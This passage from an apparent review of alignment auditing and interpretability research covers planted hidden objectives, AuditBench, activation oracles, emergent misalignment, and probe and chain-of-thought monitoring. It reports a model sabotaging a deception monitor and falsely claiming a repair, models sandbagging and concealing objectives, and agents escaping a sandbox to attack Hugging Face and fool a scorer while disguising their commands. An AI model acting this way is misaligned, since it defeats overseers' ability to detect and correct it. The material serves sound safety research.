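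This approach would be harder to apply to a language model. The researchers could tell which concepts were worth studying because those concepts led to better moves, and the people learning them were among the best players in the world. Most of what a language model does has no comparable score, so researchers who found an unnamed direction would need another way to choose examples of it and judge whether it mattered.

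## Audits of models with deliberately hidden behaviour

When a search of a released model finds nothing bad, nobody knows whether the model has no bad behaviour or the search missed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking other people, or AI agents, to find it. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can count how often each method misses it.

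### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The J-lens later detected the same objective through the words "reward" and "bias".

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and described its stages in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on synthetic documents written as if researchers had discovered 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. They then trained it to exploit these biases in its answers, and finally not to reveal this objective when questioned. The concealment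 was consistent with the documents, because one of the 52 biases was a strong preference against responses that admitted to such flaws.

Marks and colleagues left five of the biases out of the practice stage. The model had only read about these five, but it exploited them too, according to *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, a set of notes on the study. It must therefore have learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

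Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Anthropic had done to it. Three had its weights and training data, and two of those three could also use sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth didn't. Marks and colleagues list sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data among the techniques that worked.

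The result suggests that access matters, although four teams are a small sample. Sparse autoencoders weren't essential, since one team succeeded without them. Every successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show how much each one helped.

AI agents can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single agent found the model's hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. If agents failed independently, at least one of just four would succeed 43% of the time. So either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the pooling step didn't always recognise a correct answer. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers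 had used the same game to develop them.

The agents' most useful tools were interpretability methods and semantic search of the training data. The search worked well partly because the data contained documents that plainly described the behaviour. Training data would usually contain no such documents about a flaw that arose by accident.

The replication also shows that a detection rate may carry over poorly from one model to another. Marks and colleagues found that asking the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and that having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both rates fell to almost zero on the replica, which had nearly the same planted objective.

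The researchers found one promising sign inside the replica. One of the 20 most active entries in an off-the-shelf autoencoder dictionary was active where the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film, and also on the training documents. But in the original Llama model, the entry mostly responded to technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label would have revealed little about the biases. The researchers knew which passages contained biases, and they say they are unsure whether the entry would have helped an auditor who didn't.

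### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They trained 14 behaviours into separate models, using two training methods for each behaviour and combining each method with either weaker or stronger training against confession. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives purely positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third presents code written to fit the tests as a complete solution.

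Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They reported in their March 2026 announcement that, before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The prefilling tool lets the agent choose the first words of the target's reply, and the text completion tool gives the target raw text to continue, with no chat format. In the versions with a helper,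 another language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results. Petri is an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
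| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best prompting tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training, and they made the agent slightly worse on models given the stronger training.

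How a behaviour was trained into the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper had achieved success rates above 80% on the models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles how those models had learned the behaviour.

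### Good evidence that an investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by asking a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether a tool's output gave evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap".

One reason is that the agent often failed to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. It also used prefilling badly, starting the target's reply with words the target would probably have said anyway.

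A tool could also distract the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the target opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them, and it spent many of its questions on ideas such as self-preservation. It identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the withholding of information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

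The hardest step was inferring the hidden behaviour from the evidence. For the model that writes code to fit the tests, the autoencoder showed entries about the input and output formats of programming competitions. Someone who knew the answer would see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. For the model with a bias against AI regulation, entries about governance and regulation did help the agent, which succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without.

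Claims that a method "can detect" a hidden behaviour often rest on checking its output against a known answer, which is much easier than finding the answer in that output. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator, though, and the researchers think more capable agents may narrow the gap.

### Describing activations in words

An investigator would have less to interpret if a tool described activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. It receives a question in ordinary language, along with one or more activation vectors from the target in place of some of the words. At each of those positions, the researchers add the target's vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, near the start of the network:

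$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to length one, and multiplying by $\lVert h\rVert$ makes it as long as the oracle's own activation. If $h$ has length 10, then both (3, 4) and (30, 40) become (6, 8). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its strength.

The oracle trained on about a million examples with known answers. It answered questions about the target's instructions, classified passages (for example, as positive or negative reviews), and predicted the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on models with planted secrets, which it had never seen in training. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's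 internals. Across three kinds of secret, it beat all such methods, and on two it matched or beat the best prompting method.

An activation oracle is a language model, so it can write a plausible answer even when the activation doesn't support it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. In AuditBench, oracles were among the best of the tools that used model internals, but their advantage was mostly limited to the models that were easier to audit.

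The training also needs questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. A "verbalizer" $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation, and a "reconstructor" $R$ tries to turn the explanation back into the activation. Training minimises the average error

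$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

so an explanation earns a better score if it contains more of what the reconstructor needs. Both models begin by practising on ordinary summaries of text, which keeps the explanations readable. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The two models could have developed a private code that only looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their points before reconstruction. The reconstruction error rose only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

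The explanations also contain many false statements, and training didn't lower the rate. When the model read text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby words was more likely to be true. Researchers could check these claims only because they had the text the model was reading, and there is no such text for checking claims about what the model intends.

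Interventions can provide some evidence there. In one test, a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer "42" when asked for an odd number. The researchers edited the explanation to describe a penalty instead of a reward, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the activation at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

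Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to agents playing the hidden-objective game. These agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without access to the model's training data. This improves on the earlier audits, whose success may have depended largely on such access. The result may still overstate how well the method would work on an unplanned objective, because this model was trained on documents that described its objective, which probably makes the objective easier to put into words.

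### Audits that include harmless models

Every target in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two that weren't. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed.

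A researcher had two hours to review the results of an automated audit, and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs. Guessing by coin flip would do this one time in 32. The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they meant to cause harm, but left it out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

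The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the researcher still gave the harmless models a noticeable chance of being saboteurs, though below 50%. Auditors did badly in a harder game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where two of five models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Using prompts and deception probes, the auditors classified one of the five correctly, and when they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly. Coin flips would average two and a half. Sabotage can leave evidence such as a deleted file or a written threat, but deliberate underperformance may leave only a low score, which a less able model would also get.

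### What a clean result is worth

As the rough calculation for attribution graphs showed, a clean result means little if the search would usually have missed the problem. That calculation ignored false alarms. If $p$ is the chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

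Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It passes 20 models with the behaviour and 855 without it, so a model that passes has about a 2.3% chance of having the behaviour. If the audit catches only 30%, it passes 70 models with the behaviour, and the chance is about 7.6%, not much below the 10% chance before the audit.

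False alarms hardly affect these figures. Eliminating them would lower the 2.3% to 2.2%. They matter much more when the audit flags a model. At 80% detection, 45 of the 125 flagged models would be harmless, compared with 45 of 75 at 30% detection.

AuditBench suggests that an overseer may not know which detection rate to use. Suppose, as before, an invented 10% prior chance of hidden behaviour and a 5% false-alarm rate. At the best tool's detection rate on the easiest models (86.6%), the chance of hidden behaviour after a clean audit would be about 1.5%. At the average rate on the hardest models (22.2%), it would be 8.3%. The two groups were trained differently, and an overseer wouldn't know which one a hidden behaviour that arose naturally would resemble.

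Repeating an audit helps less than its average detection rate suggests, because the average can combine behaviours that the auditor almost always finds with others it almost never finds. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent usually found the concern for animals, but found the bias against AI regulation only once in 16 runs on one model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an audit catches half of all such behaviours 60% of the time and the other half never, for an average of 30%. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a hidden behaviour after ten clean audits would still be 5.3%. It would be 0.3% if each audit independently had a 30% chance of catching any behaviour. Trying a different method is therefore often more useful than repeating the same one.

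### Planted and natural behaviour

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, so detection rates from these audits may not apply to natural behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that developed over the whole of training might be more spread out. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose extra training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat.

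But planted behaviours may also be harder to find. The models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, and a model with an ordinary bad habit wouldn't have had that training. A natural fault might also show up in thousands of everyday conversations before anyone audits the model. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so one can't simply adjust the measured rates up or down.

The auditors in these tests also know more than they would in a real audit. AuditBench's agent is told to find a planted behaviour and must submit guesses, so it has no reason to stop early and declare the model safe. An auditor of a new model can stop at any time and is probably under pressure to approve its release. Including harmless models in the tests reduces this difference, but the auditors still know that some of the models are likely to be harmful.

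A deeper problem for anyone looking for unknown behaviours is that researchers can plant only those they have thought of. Their lists lean towards things people already worry about, such as secret loyalties and sabotage, so a method could do well by checking for familiar dangers. In an early version of AuditBench, an error in the training data accidentally caused some models to continue past the end of an answer and write an imaginary reply from the user. When the researchers had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for anything unplanned, it flagged this behaviour in about a fifth of them. They corrected the data and repeated the experiments. The scoring counted only the planted behaviour, so an agent that had reported the fault would have received no credit for it.

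Even so, planting behaviours may be the only way to count how many an audit misses. It also lets researchers compare tools on the same models, and without it the tool-to-agent gap might have gone unnoticed. Failed audits are more informative than successful ones, because an audit that misses an overt saboteur gives little reason to trust it with a subtle one, while catching the overt one only shows that it can pass an easy test. Some of the methods have also worked outside auditing games. The red-teaming agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours and also found unplanned ones in Claude 4 models.

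The tests would be more convincing if the behaviours arose more naturally. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends building test models through a process that could plausibly produce the same fault in a real model, such as rewarding a model for tasks on which it can cheat. The test model's internal representations are then more likely to resemble those of the real model. But the researchers would no longer know exactly what they had planted, and would have to investigate the model themselves before they could score anyone else's audit.

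## How developers investigate their own models

In an audit with planted behaviour, someone already knows what there is to find. When a real model has surprised its developers, people have usually noticed the behaviour first and looked for an internal cause later, if at all.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied surprise dates from early 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. None of the requests asked for security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code didn't do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The flaws alone therefore can't fully explain the behavior. What the code implies about its author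 also seems to matter, since quietly giving a user unsafe code suggests a careless or hostile assistant, and supplying a requested example for a security class doesn't.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot in a dataset.

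The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so they took the result as a sign that broad misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

### The toxic persona feature

To find that representation, the OpenAI team compared the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training data. They then ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour and calculated, for each entry $i$,

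$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the entry's average strength over the prompts. This gave them 1,000 entries whose activity had risen after training on bad answers.

An entry could become more active without causing the misalignment, so the researchers tested the entries by steering. They added each entry's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made those models behave better.

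Of the ten features, the one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model answer like a comic villain, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

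Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Making a bad character more prominent is one way to make insecure code more likely, but it also affects what the model says about unrelated subjects, such as robbing banks. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that this broad change is easier for a model to learn than one limited to code.

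Turning up the toxic persona feature produced only some kinds of misbehavior. It led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas turning up a sarcasm feature could produce such errors. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns.

Later work supports the general account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering an aligned model with one of these features could make it give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

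A feature found by comparing a model before and after training might be an effect of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) better tests whether the structure existed beforehand by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned training and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. The explanation remains contested, partly because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, each rival account has support from a different combination of data, models and training methods, so one can't test them against each other.

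### Reversing the change

Further training quickly reversed the visible misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, using just over a hundred examples. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

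A low score on a misalignment test doesn't show that the underlying structure has gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which made the questions look more like the insecure code data, the model showed substantial misalignment on two of them.

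A developer who found the problem, retrained the model and repeated the same test would think the repair had worked. The next step would be to check whether the persona features still activate under the coding prompt, or under other prompts nobody has tried. This check would cover only the features already linked to this kind of misbehaviour.

### Behaviour first, mechanism afterwards

OpenAI's team found the toxic persona because Betley and colleagues had already found the misbehaviour. The team used prompts known to provoke that misbehaviour both to choose features and to test them. They acknowledge that this audit was easy, since a language model could recognise the bad answers and finding them didn't require repeated sampling. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so its effects were likely to be among the largest internal changes. Comparing the model before and after months of varied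 training might reveal thousands of changes, most of them harmless.

The study contains some evidence that features could give earlier warning of misalignment. When the team mixed bad examples into a dataset of 6,000, only 300 were enough to clearly raise activity in the toxic persona feature, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only once bad health advice made up a quarter of the data, or insecure code three-quarters. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

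By then, though, the researchers knew which of 2.1 million features to watch. They also repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, which is a more relevant test for an unknown problem. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A person could read 100 labels in an afternoon and might well be worried by "toxic persona". But the ranking couldn't show that the feature caused misbehaviour. That requires the steering test, which needs a behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues leave open how to run that test for a problem nobody has seen.

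Narrow fine-tuning may also be a poor model of ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports an argument that mixing in harmless data would make such experiments more realistic. It also describes a case in which training on harmless but outdated bird names changed the identity a model seemed to adopt, so checking a dataset for malicious examples wouldn't be enough.

### Internal inspection in system cards

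Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's recent cards include inspections of the model's internals. One of the main uses of these inspections is to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its good scores misleading.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test and reran alignment tests. Some misbehaviour became more common, but the company still considered the model better aligned than its predecessors. Similarly, in the later J-lens experiment on the same model, blackmail in one scenario rose from none to 7% of runs. Anthropic also tested for evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

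Anthropic tried out activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model's system card also shows that counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to tell whether it recognises tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that the model mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, which would normally be an improvement. But other analysis, by Anthropic and by outsiders, suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests better and mention them less.

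Anthropic then began inspecting model internals during training as well. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it chose autoencoder features for concepts such as cheating, deception, distress and evaluation awareness. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card, an automated system periodically sampled transcripts from the model's later training and checked them for these features. This could catch a known problem that the text doesn't reveal. The check still covers only concepts that someone chose to look for, even though the autoencoder learned its features without a preset list of concepts.

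In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This affects the remedy, because a model that deletes files by mistake may need better information about what it is deleting, while one that represents the deletion as forbidden and does it anyway has a different problem. However, as with the word "manipulation" in a J-lens readout, the internal representation may simply be an accurate description of the action.

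These inspections seem to have affected the safety judgement less than the behavioural tests did. Anthropic used its behavioural tests to rank Mythos 5's alignment as about level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of earlier Claude models. Internal inspection helped explain some of the behaviour and showed where a good score might be misleading. This was useful, particularly for Opus 4.6, where the inspection counted against a reassuring trend, but it is a much weaker use of inspection than treating a clean result as evidence that nothing is wrong.

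### Reading the chain of thought

For models that reason in text before acting, developers have an easier source of evidence in the chain of thought, which a person or another language model can read. For example, OpenAI's misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reader could notice this without an autoencoder, but the persona's effect on the answers still had to be established.

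The chain of thought gives an investigator whole sentences in order, often with reasons, while a probe gives a score and the J-lens gives a list of words. But a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, or reason internally without writing any of it down. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper with several co-authors from OpenAI called reading the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable. If a grader reads the chain of thought and penalizes bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them, which is easier than learning not to have them. OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, but has disclosed that they did see it in some training runs for several released models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made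 the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models, including Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and called for auditing methods that go beyond chain of thought.

### What investigators used after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its tests had missed and that staff observed while using a long-running model internally. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and started monitoring whole sequences of actions.

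That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit specified software vulnerabilities. Many of the tasks were impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

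Their conclusions rest mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. Neither dataset contained activations. The investigators also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't query it. The company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This restriction is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevents experiments on the model's internals for as long as it lasts.

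The agents' chains of thought were essential for working out why they did this. Their reasoning indicated that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing impossible tasks. Their actions alone might have suggested that they were there to steal answers. The reasoning also showed that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical when they joined it.

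The agents' chains of thought were in one respect more trustworthy than the record of their actions. Some agents developed ways to display one command while running another because they believed the scorer would check their actions, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. The agents didn't seem interested in falsifying their chains of thought. The investigators weren't sure why, but thought it might be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the investigation relied on a property that a change in training could remove.

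There was also far too much text for the investigators to read, so they had to leave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analyst agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described how an agent had submitted malicious code with stolen credentials and a misleading label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

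The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had argued shortly before the investigation began that investigators should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address its cause. Comparing a model's internals at different points in training, as Wang and colleagues did, might help, but developers would have to keep the intermediate versions and give investigators a secure way to run them.

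### Probes as a first filter

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a monitoring system in response to the attack. The system starts with activation classifiers, which are probes that check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If a probe detects a possible problem, AI investigators examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

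A more detailed account followed on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sets the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review. This sample is a good way to estimate how much the probes miss, but it is unlikely to include any particular miss. If the probes repeatedly missed the same kind of incident, it would take 14 incidents for reviewers to have a better-than-even chance of seeing at least one.

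OpenAI is most worried about its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and its staff's use of its Codex coding agent. For these, it skips the probes and has a language model read the reasoning and actions. For other activity, the probes mainly help decide what should get this check, which takes more compute than the probes.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test favored the system because OpenAI built it after learning what had happened. A new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and the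 monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. However, this violation was also of a familiar kind and visible in the model's actions.

### What inspection has to deliver

People who agree that inspecting internals is worthwhile disagree about how much to expect from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set an ambitious target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, something like a brain scan for models that could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power as well as flaws nobody had thought of. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei considered this urgent because very powerful systems might arrive at about the same time, and he thought it unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they work.

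Anthropic has made some progress since then. Its researchers can read unspoken reasoning steps in a commercial model, and its system cards now regularly include inspection of internals. But the published evidence falls far short of showing that these methods can "reliably" detect "most" problems. Anthropic's own researchers said that a clean result from attribution graphs should change one's mind only slightly, and in AuditBench the tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. The goal is also difficult to test, since nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems from which to calculate the share detected.

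Neel Nanda argued the following month that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. His reasons included that current methods make errors, that it is hard to show something is absent, and that more advanced models may be harder to understand. He didn't think behavioural tests were reliable either, and concluded that interpretability should be one of several imperfect defences.

An extra defence, like a repeated audit, adds little if it misses the same cases as the others. Internal methods are attractive because they can fail for different reasons from a monitor that reads the chain of thought. A probe trained on transcripts labelled by such a monitor might lose much of this advantage, since it could learn to miss the same cases as the monitor.

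In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic" programme that largely gives up on reverse-engineering whole models. They recommend starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring whether it helps on a task with a checkable result. Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 fits this description well, so the two companies differ less in practice than in their stated ambitions. Nanda's response to Cammarata's claims about readable neurons shows that he has not become noticeably more optimistic since. His programme seems the better guide to what current tools can do. Its weakness is that it only covers problems someone can already state and measure, so some open-ended searching for unknown ones has to continue alongside it.

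In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In earlier sketches, Anthropic aimed to establish a limit on the probability of catastrophe, if possible.

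A safety case doesn't require a complete account of the model's internals. It could rest mostly on containment strong enough to prevent serious harm whatever the model's goals. But if a developer argues that a model is safe because inspection found no sign of deception, the case needs an estimate of how often the inspection would miss deception. The audit results suggest that this estimate could be far too low for a kind of behaviour the auditors hadn't tested.

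OpenAI's initial guidelines focus more on behavioural and organisational safeguards than on understanding models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the safeguards include tamper-proof transcripts, hiding the chain of thought from automatic graders, and stopping a run if the model recognises tests too often. Internal inspection is well suited to the last of these. By a threshold based only on what a model writes, Opus 4.6 would have looked like an improvement, and training could push a model below the threshold by teaching it not to mention that it recognises a test.

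By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. During research it relies heavily on sandboxes and security because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It has since proposed that all leading developers adopt shared checks, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that the proposal leaves open the threshold for passing and how a developer would show that a model had met it.

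## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

People often say that larger models are more opaque. This could mean that they have more parts, that each part is harder to read, that the parts interact in more ways, or that they contain structure smaller models lack. Arithmetic gives the number of parts and possible interactions. Only experiments can show whether the parts are harder to read and whether any of the structure is new, and the experiments so far are fairly weak.

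### Counting neurons and pairs

GPT-2 XL, whose neurons OpenAI tried to label in 2023, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers of 6,400. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, according to Partimus' *qwen3 32b*, a page of technical specifications. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model of the same design lists 25,600 neurons per layer. At that width, Qwen3-32B has 1,638,400 neurons, a little over five times as many as GPT-2 XL.

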